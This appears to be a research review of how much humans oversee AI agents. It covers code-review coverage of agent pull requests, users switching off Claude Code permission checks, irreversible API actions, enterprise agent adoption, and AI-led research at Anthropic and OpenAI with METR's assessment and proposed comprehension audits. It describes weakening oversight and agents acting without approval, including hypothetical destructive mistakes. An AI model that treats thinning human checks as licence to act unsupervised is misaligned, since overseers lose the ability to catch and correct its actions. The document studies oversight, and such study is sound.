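The steepest decline was among 42 "fleet operators", the researchers' term for accounts with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of this fall came from repositories that entered the sample later. In repositories that were active throughout, the June 2026 figure was 44%. Some of these accounts may well belong to one person running many agents, but the researchers defined the group only by volume and make no claim about its use of AI.

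These 42 accounts explain nearly all of the fall in review coverage across the projects. The share of merged pull requests that people reviewed, estimated from the monthly figures, fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. Without them, the rate was about 77% at both dates. The typical contributor's work got as much review as before, but a growing share of the code came from accounts whose work got little.

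For pull requests without detected AI use, human comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 in June 2026. For those with AI use, the June 2026 figure was 1.44. Much of this decline is due to larger changes. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Some of the extra lines may need little reading, since the count includes files that other programs generate. But if the rest needed as much care as before, reviewers were giving each line less of it.

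### Review on GitHub since mid-2025

The best evidence that review is recovering comes from Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. They sampled 3,000 GitHub repositories with both human and agent pull requests, and downloaded the full history up to February 2026 of the 2,860 they could retrieve. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

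Other measures moved the same way. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The median time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for a human's. In projects that merged some work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests had no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Reviewers seem to have focused on the changes they thought riskier. That would fit the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, in which 239 practitioners said their willingness to review AI-written work depended on its scope, its evidence of testing and whether somebody would take responsibility for it.

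The fall from over 50% to 12% is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the monthly figures do not follow a fixed set of repositories, because new ones kept adopting agents during the period. If the later adopters were more careful, the average would have improved even if no project changed its habits. The sample also covers only merged changes, not pull requests that maintainers ignored or rejected.

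Deciding who counts as a reviewer is a bigger difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by which people took part in the discussion. The table gives the percentage in each group, averaged across projects over the whole period. The first row is well above the February figures because it includes the early months and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

| People in the discussion | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
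|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1 | 21.5 |
| One other person | 4.6 | 18.7 |
| Several people | 20.8 | 29.3 |

Review of human work is independent when somebody other than the author takes part, which happened in 48.0% of cases. Whether agents' work was independently reviewed more or less often than that depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agents' pull requests had independent review. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, only 25.4% did.

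The stricter count seems better for most purposes, because a developer's review of code they asked an agent to write is worth less than a colleague's. The developer brings the same misunderstandings to the request and to the review, and usually wants the feature merged. Their review still has some value, because they did not write the code and may see slips that its author would have missed.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by an agent called Devin, with 953 human ones in five repositories. Another account approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the human ones. But approval mattered more for agents, since only 12% of their unapproved pull requests were merged, against 61% of the unapproved human ones, most of which the authors merged themselves. These rates imply that about 81% of the merged agent pull requests had approval from another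 account, compared with 64% of the merged human ones. Agents therefore appear to face stricter review, but the result can depend on whose account is used. Devin works through its own account, so "another account" can include the developer who gave it the job.

### Is review recovering or eroding?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion than Agarwal and colleagues. It used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient with everyone.

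Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably inspecting agents' code less closely, but acknowledge that the code may have improved. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust good code would have approved more of it while inspecting it just as thoroughly, and that the fall in comments suggests less inspection. This argument is weak, because cleaner code also needs fewer comments. Their better evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval more strongly than the calendar date did. If improving agents explained the rise in approvals, the date should have mattered. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports the same pattern, but from the same data. Each reviewer's experience also grows over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date.

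Agarwal and colleagues examined whether a person had reviewed a change, and their clearest evidence runs from mid-2025 to early 2026. Yu and colleagues looked only at reviews that took place, and their data stop in July 2025. So more changes could be getting a review while the average review becomes more cursory. Nobody has yet followed the same reviewers through 2026, and neither study measured how many errors reviewers caught.

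The evidence that review coverage has recovered on GitHub currently looks stronger than the evidence that reviews there have become less thorough. Still, three sets of records from different places show fewer written comments relative to the amount of code or the number of reviews. The drop in comments may have causes other than less careful review, but there is little sign that reviewers are checking code more closely as the volume grows.

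### Reconciling the studies

Much of the disagreement over how much review takes place comes from differing definitions, which the table shows side by side. The comparison column gives the figure for human work in the same set of projects, except in the firm's row, which gives its rate before the target.

| Study | Setting | What counts as human review | Agent or AI-assisted work | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
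| He and colleagues | One firm, April 2026 | Any review by a person other than the author | 68% of all pull requests, about 90% of them AI-labelled | 89% |
| He and colleagues | The same | A written comment | About 21% | About 39% |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Popular GitHub projects with sampled human work, 2025 | A written comment | 30% | 31% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GitHub projects that use agents, February 2026 | Any person taking part, including the developer who invoked the agent | About 88% of merged work | About 86% |
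| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Open-source AI projects, June 2026 | A formal review by a person other than the author | 71% of merged work | 79% |

When a silent approval counts as review, the firm's 68% is close to the 71% in open-source AI projects. When only written comments count, the firm's 21% is also fairly close to the 30% on GitHub. The 88% is the highest figure because it uses the loosest definition, and it would be lower if it excluded the developer who invoked the agent. At the firm, that developer is normally the author of the pull request, so the 68% already excludes them. Many of those developers presumably read the agent's code before proposing it, but the records don't show whether they did.

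Coverage fell at the firm and rose on GitHub, and differences in definition do not explain why. The most likely reason is that open-source maintainers can refuse pull requests, or leave them open for months if they have no time to read them. In the five repositories of *Merged, Not Measured*, only 41% of agents' pull requests were merged, against 80% of human ones. The firm was still merging about 85% of all pull requests in April 2026, after its volume had tripled. It had made merged pull requests the measure of success, which gave its engineers good reason to help get each other's work merged. When agents produce more code than people can read, a firm with a target to meet can't let the surplus wait as an open-source project can, so it has to find more reviewers or merge code that fewer people have read.

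## How freely are agents allowed to act?

Reviewing a pull request may catch a mistake in the code, but it happens too late to stop an agent from deleting a database while writing that code. To prevent that, somebody has to limit what the agent can do, approve its actions in advance, or watch it and interrupt. Coding agents now often run without step-by-step approval. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Companies kept agents under tighter control in other kinds of work, at least in 2025, when researchers last surveyed them closely.

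### How long coding agents run

The most detailed evidence is the study of agent autonomy that Anthropic published in February 2026. It used data from Claude Code and from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The researchers could follow whole Claude Code sessions, but nearly all of those are about software. The API data covers thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but the researchers could examine only individual tool calls, not the sequence of actions each belonged to. For privacy reasons, Claude read and classified the transcripts instead of the researchers, who checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

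Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that this was because the new users who doubled the user base between January and mid-February gave the agent shorter tasks, and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

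The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Outside data only partly support this. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software analytics, uses Claude Code records from the company's customers up to late April 2026. The median turn was one minute, the shortest its method can record, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. That percentile was fairly steady for the Claude model Opus 4.6, but it spiked above 150 minutes soon after the model's successor came out, then settled near 90.

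A long turn may also involve little independent work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another that did little except look at something every ten minutes. The amount of code added is a better indicator of independent work. The longest turns with little human involvement added a net average of about 11,800 lines, far more than a colleague could read closely in one sitting.

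### Who turns off the approval prompts

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. This share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

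These curves may partly reflect who becomes an experienced user. The auto-approve data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more inclined to use auto-approve from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise could also come from people eventually changing a default they never liked.

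Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. It also reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rule letting some shell commands run without approval, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to allowing everything.

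The 25% falls between February's figures for new and experienced users, so it doesn't show a clear rise in fully auto-approved sessions. The growth in standing rules is better evidence that people were loosening control. Later figures will be harder to interpret because in August Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated classifier screens actions in place of the user, so a user who never sees a permission prompt may just have kept the default settings.

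### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users, but not necessarily less. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring.

The share of auto-approved sessions is about 20 percentage points higher among experienced users than new ones, and the share of interrupted turns is about 4 points higher. This suggests that experienced users have not stopped watching altogether. If they had, interruptions should have fallen. The extra interruptions may even outnumber the rejections that users gave up by switching off prompts. Users reject only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. If both groups' turns are similar and rejections are independent,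 a turn would need more than seven prompts before the lost rejections outweighed the extra interruptions, and many turns are probably too short for that.

Experienced users may get more work out of each turn, so stopping the agent as often per turn can mean supervising it less closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about five actions when Claude rated the user a novice at the task, and about twelve when it rated the user an expert. If new and long-standing users differ in the same way, interruptions would fall from about 1 per 100 actions among new users to 0.75 among long-standing users, even though the rate per turn nearly doubles. That assumption is only a rough guess, since someone can use Claude Code daily and still be a novice at a particular task.

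The averages could also combine two groups of turns. If 40% of experienced users' turns run on full auto-approve, an overall interruption rate of 9% could mean that these users interrupt 15% of their other turns and none of the auto-approved ones. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to compare interruption rates with and without auto-approve among equally experienced users.

Users mostly interrupt agents for mundane reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Corrections show that users were paying attention, but few of these reasons suggest that they were stopping a dangerous command. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt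 harder tasks. But among its own staff, who know the tool well, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models may explain both changes.

The agent also initiates some pauses. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Such pauses are useful when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against mistakes it makes confidently.

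Anthropic's case is stronger if step-by-step approval was never much of a check. A 97% approval rate is little evidence of that by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings as they saw more of them, which fits AWS's warning about rubber-stamping. People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands, since they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic used Claude to classify the 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only about 20% of those about how to do it.

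That division of labour works well for getting the right feature built, but it doesn't cover every risk. A user can approve a sensible plan to tidy up old files, and the agent can still delete the wrong folder while carrying it out.

These records miss some of the checking. An interview study cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits in advance, planning together, monitoring in real time and reviewing the result afterwards. Interruptions are evidence only of real-time monitoring. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, little is known about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take.

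Experienced users probably supervise differently, and their interruptions are good evidence that many of them are still paying attention, though they probably check less per action. They may catch just as many serious errors as before, because they caught so few through the prompts they gave up, but Anthropic's usage data can't show whether they do.

### Actions through the API

Anthropic also drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, exaggerates this, since more than half of the calls were for something else. Software projects also involve many repeated file edits, so they make up a larger share of calls than of the jobs people give to agents.

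About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The 73% is probably too high, because when the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes counted a person as involved when none was, for example when the agent was only processing a message that a person had written. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement. So at least a quarter of the calls probably had no visible human involvement, though customers may have reviewed some of them later.

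Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. People were visibly involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security holes. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. That explains the drop, but agents are still supervised less on the tasks where they have the most room to go wrong.

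The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample. If these were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one, but the chance almost certainly varies by task. An agent that sends reminders takes irreversible actions constantly, while one that edits a draft may never take any. Most important, the averages don't show how many of the irreversible actions had nobody involved. Because at least a quarter of all calls had nobody involved, the number could be anywhere from none of the 8,000 to all of them.

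Claude also scored groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. That risk score is surprisingly low if the agents were trading real money, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they were. They also believe many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of work than for judging how dangerous each kind is.

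All of this comes from one company's models. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provides a check across vendors. Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main standard for connecting agents to other software. He separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Judging by downloads, action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

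Most action tools were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast. A download doesn't prove that any agent used the tool. Developers can also let an agent make payments but still require a person to approve each one.

### How common agents are in organisations

Figures for AI use in business often cover more than agents, so they can mislead readers about how common agents are. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of U.S. firms used AI of any kind from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. A firm that uses a chatbot to edit its advertisements counts the same in these figures as one that lets an agent issue refunds.

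Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", then broadened the question to "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent jump in reported AI use at that point came from the new wording, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

Adoption rates also depend on whether one counts firms or individuals. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025, but about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Most firms are small, and large ones use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% rose to 32% when larger employers were given more weight. It also found that 66% of users relied on AI only to augment people's tasks. If those users are the same 18% of firms, only about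 6% of U.S. firms used AI for anything beyond helping with a person's task.

For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, and asked specifically about agents. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots in at least one part of the business. The share was 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, it was 22% in both years.

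The rise at large organisations is too big to be sampling noise, with 595 respondents in that group, but the sample doesn't represent businesses in general. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, several times the Census rate. Scaling can also be narrow, as no single business function, such as IT or marketing, had more than 12% of respondents scaling agents in it. McKinsey also defined agents by what they can do, as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps", so a company that requires an employee to approve every step could still answer yes.

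*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what agents may do alone. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 people building them, then kept the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Sixty of those responses gave the number of steps an agent took before a person had to intervene. The number was at most ten in 68% of them and fewer than five in 47%.

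The interviews suggest that these limits were deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One team's agent diagnosed faults in live systems but could only write reports for engineers. Another team's agent recommended fixes, which engineers then carried out. Such agents stop at suggesting or drafting on the ladder of delegation. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. Just over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, and teams said they started internally because mistakes there did less harm.

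Pan and colleagues warn that their percentages are not fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Many participants came through the researchers' own networks, and with 60 answers, the 68% has a margin of error of about 12 points before accounting for any bias from that recruitment. The number of steps also doesn't show how much power an agent has, since ten steps could mean reading ten documents or making ten payments. The results are also a year old. One prompt in Claude Code now leads to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, so an ordinary coding request can reach the limit most of these teams set for their agents.

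The least data exists on the agents most likely to run unattended. None of these surveys counted the organisations that let agents act with nobody approving or watching. About a third of the systems that Pan and colleagues asked about ran for more than ten steps, but a person may still have intervened after that. Anthropic's Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, where a user is present to give instructions. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out, which would include agents that other programs start automatically, is "a substantial share of activity".

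## How much research do AI systems carry out?

At the companies that build the leading AI models, agents now do much of the hands-on work of research, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing failed runs. The companies say people still choose the questions and approve the results. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its research and development, and OpenAI reports that its agents run for about three hours for every hour its researchers work. Scientists elsewhere use AI mainly to analyse data and to write.

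Research is often harder to check than software. A bug may make a test fail, but an experiment can run without errors and still support a false conclusion because it measured the wrong thing or compared two models unfairly.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* when Anthropic released it in September. Anthropic's measure, the R&D Automation Index, uses an automation scale from the research group Epoch AI. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

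*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes this definition and adds that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of Anthropic's research and development. If almost none of the work ranks above "leads", AI collaborates without leading on roughly two-thirds of it.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new dataset makes a model better at arithmetic. If Claude designs the comparison, writes the code, launches the runs and drafts the conclusion, and the researcher approves it, Claude has led the task. This definition applies even if the researcher reads only the last paragraph of the conclusion before approving it. The arrangement is close to the third step of the ladder of delegation, where the AI acts after approval, but here the researcher approves the finished output instead of each action.

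The jump from under 1% to 26% probably exaggerates how fast Claude's contribution grew. If Claude did 45% of a typical task in February and 55% in August, its contribution would have grown by only about a fifth, but the task would now count as one where Claude did "most" of the work. Many tasks may have been just below that threshold in February.

Anthropic's own models did the rating. If they consistently rated AI's role too high, that can't explain the rise, because February's figure would have been inflated as well. They may also have understated the share of AI-led work, since in Anthropic's earlier study of tool calls Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The size of either error is unknown without an outside check on a sample of the ratings.

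### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements itself, and it declared success in the month it had promised. Still, the announcement was not simply advertising, since OpenAI's chief scientist called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

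The agents still often need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the "intern" probably needs help with most tasks of a few days.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. This kept guesses out of the data, but it also removed much of the research that is hardest to check. Success rates on the remaining tasks rose between January and July, but agents may have improved less on the excluded ones.

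Interventions are also an ambiguous sign of oversight. *Comprehension Audits* points out that a researcher who intervenes may have understood the code and found a flaw, or may have seen a bad result and told the agent to try again.

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the 3.1 figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also a rough measure of work, since it includes waiting.

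Assuming an eight-hour day, 3.1 agent-workdays is about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, so a researcher who spent two hours a day checking would have about five minutes for each hour of agent work. The heaviest users probably have much less time per hour of agent work. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000.

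OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs grew notably afterwards. But the amount of text is weak evidence of who makes the decisions, because an agent can recommend abandoning a line of research in one sentence, while the code to test an idea may run to thousands of lines.

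Researchers at OpenAI are also running more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though it cautions that its computing power grew significantly over the same period. Researchers ask each other for technical help less often. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. This saves time, but the sessions presumably also gave a second person a chance to look at the experiment.

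### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside assessment comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

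METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

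These estimates allow a rough calculation of AI's contribution. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, that extra help accounts for 40% of current progress (0.8 ÷ 2). The same calculation gives about 18% at the low end of METR's range and about 53% at the high end. These figures exclude the help AI already gave before October 2025. They also don't measure how much of the research AI carried out, because a better tool can speed up a person who still does the thinking.

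Staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This is compatible with Claude "leading" 26% of the work, since a person supervises all of those tasks, but it suggests that the 26% is not research Claude does alone.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR called the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers.

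Even accurate answers would be compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole gets faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

With *f* = 55% and *s* = 12, the result is about 2. Most of the time then goes to the other 45% of the work, which might include waiting for training runs or deciding what to try next.

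METR's own estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on an index of benchmark scores, which may overstate real progress because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look fast.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. His argument about speed is fair, but the redactions mean that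 outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

Access changed the conclusions. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

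Anthropic had based an earlier judgement on even weaker evidence. By February 2026, most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Each employee's answer accounted for about six percentage points of the result.

### Do researchers still read the code?

*Comprehension Audits* quotes three people at these companies who describe losing touch with their agents' work. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts on X under the pseudonym roon, wrote that there was no choice but to have a second copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, read what the first had produced. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half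 model generations earlier. An anonymous employee quoted in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Three quotations can't show how common this is, especially in a paper that argues for more human understanding. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave a broader description in July 2026, when he set out the steps by which organisations adopt AI and put Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, automated reviews and controls on the agents' inputs serve as guardrails, and people step in only for exceptions. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands may run at once.

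Cherny was describing software development in general, so some research teams may supervise more closely. But if managing by exception is normal at Anthropic, the human approval in the definition of "leads" may often mean little more than that nobody objected.

A researcher who doesn't read the code can still check the research, for instance by looking at the graphs or repeating a run with different settings, but these checks miss some errors. If an agent accidentally tests a model on questions from the model's training data, the scores will look excellent every time, and the surest way to find the mistake is to read the code that selects the questions.

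### Auditing people's understanding

*Comprehension Audits* proposes that companies regularly test whether their researchers understand what their agents have made. An auditor picks a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to the way the company trains a model, and calls in the people responsible at short notice to answer questions for up to about ninety minutes, as in a thesis defense. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

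Together, the contributors have to show that they thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, and that they know the findings well. They don't have to explain why the resulting AI model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until they can show the required understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

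Auditing a random sample is enough to detect a widespread problem. If people would fail on a share *p* of all contributions, the chance that *n* random audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. The table shows the number of audits needed at other failure rates.

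| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every failure, but this matters little when the failure rate is high. If the true rate were 25% and the auditors recognised only 70% of failures, 17 audits would still have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

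Finding no failures is less reassuring than the 99% figure makes it seem. If the failure rate is 5%, there is a 42% chance that 17 audits find nothing. Even if all 17 teams passed, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, at the 95% confidence level. The sample also has to come from across the company, because several contributions from one careful team would reveal little about the others. The paper recommends that, when failures are rare, auditors also look for warning signs such as very short human reviews.

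No company has tried these audits yet. The paper proposes a pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is little time for a leading AI company, so the larger obstacle is probably the pause in work after a failed audit, during which a competitor would keep working.

The paper's claim that approval without comprehension is "meaningless" seems too strong, because people in large projects have always approved work they don't fully understand. The head of a software project with 200 engineers can't read most of its code, and relies on tests and on the people who wrote it. Similarly, a researcher who tries an agent's new training method on fresh data learns something useful about the method without reading the code.

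The proposed audits are more moderate than that claim because they allow the understanding to be spread across a team. When people do the work themselves, somebody usually understands each part, at least while writing it. When an agent writes a part and a person approves it from a summary, there may never have been anybody who understood it. Good tests can make up for this if everyone agrees on what the code should do, but in research the test itself is often in doubt.

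### Can agents produce research that experts accept?

AI systems are now very good at repeating research that people have done. The benchmark CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's findings from the original code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024, and that fifteen months later they scored too high for the benchmark to be of much further use.

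In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent test of original research. Agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, so they could hardly have copied the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and the authors may have judged the work more harshly because they had already answered the questions in their own way. The results are consistent with accounts from OpenAI and METR, in which agents can build and run an experiment but need a person to judge its value. A company's count of completed tasks can overstate the amount of usable research, because an agent can finish everything it was asked to do and still produce a paper that the relevant experts would reject.

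### Research outside the AI companies

AI researchers hand far more work to agents than other scientists do. *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the results of Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude from August and September 2026. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2% of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2% of the research sessions in Claude Code. Researchers in medicine and the laboratory sciences used Claude relatively little.

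The table compares what researchers used Claude for with how they spend their working time. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Share of working time | Share of Claude research sessions | Share of Claude Code research sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing data | 27.6 | 33.7 | 48.1 |
| Writing and communication | 16 | 32 | Not reported |
| Collecting data | 28.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Forming ideas and hypotheses | 7.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

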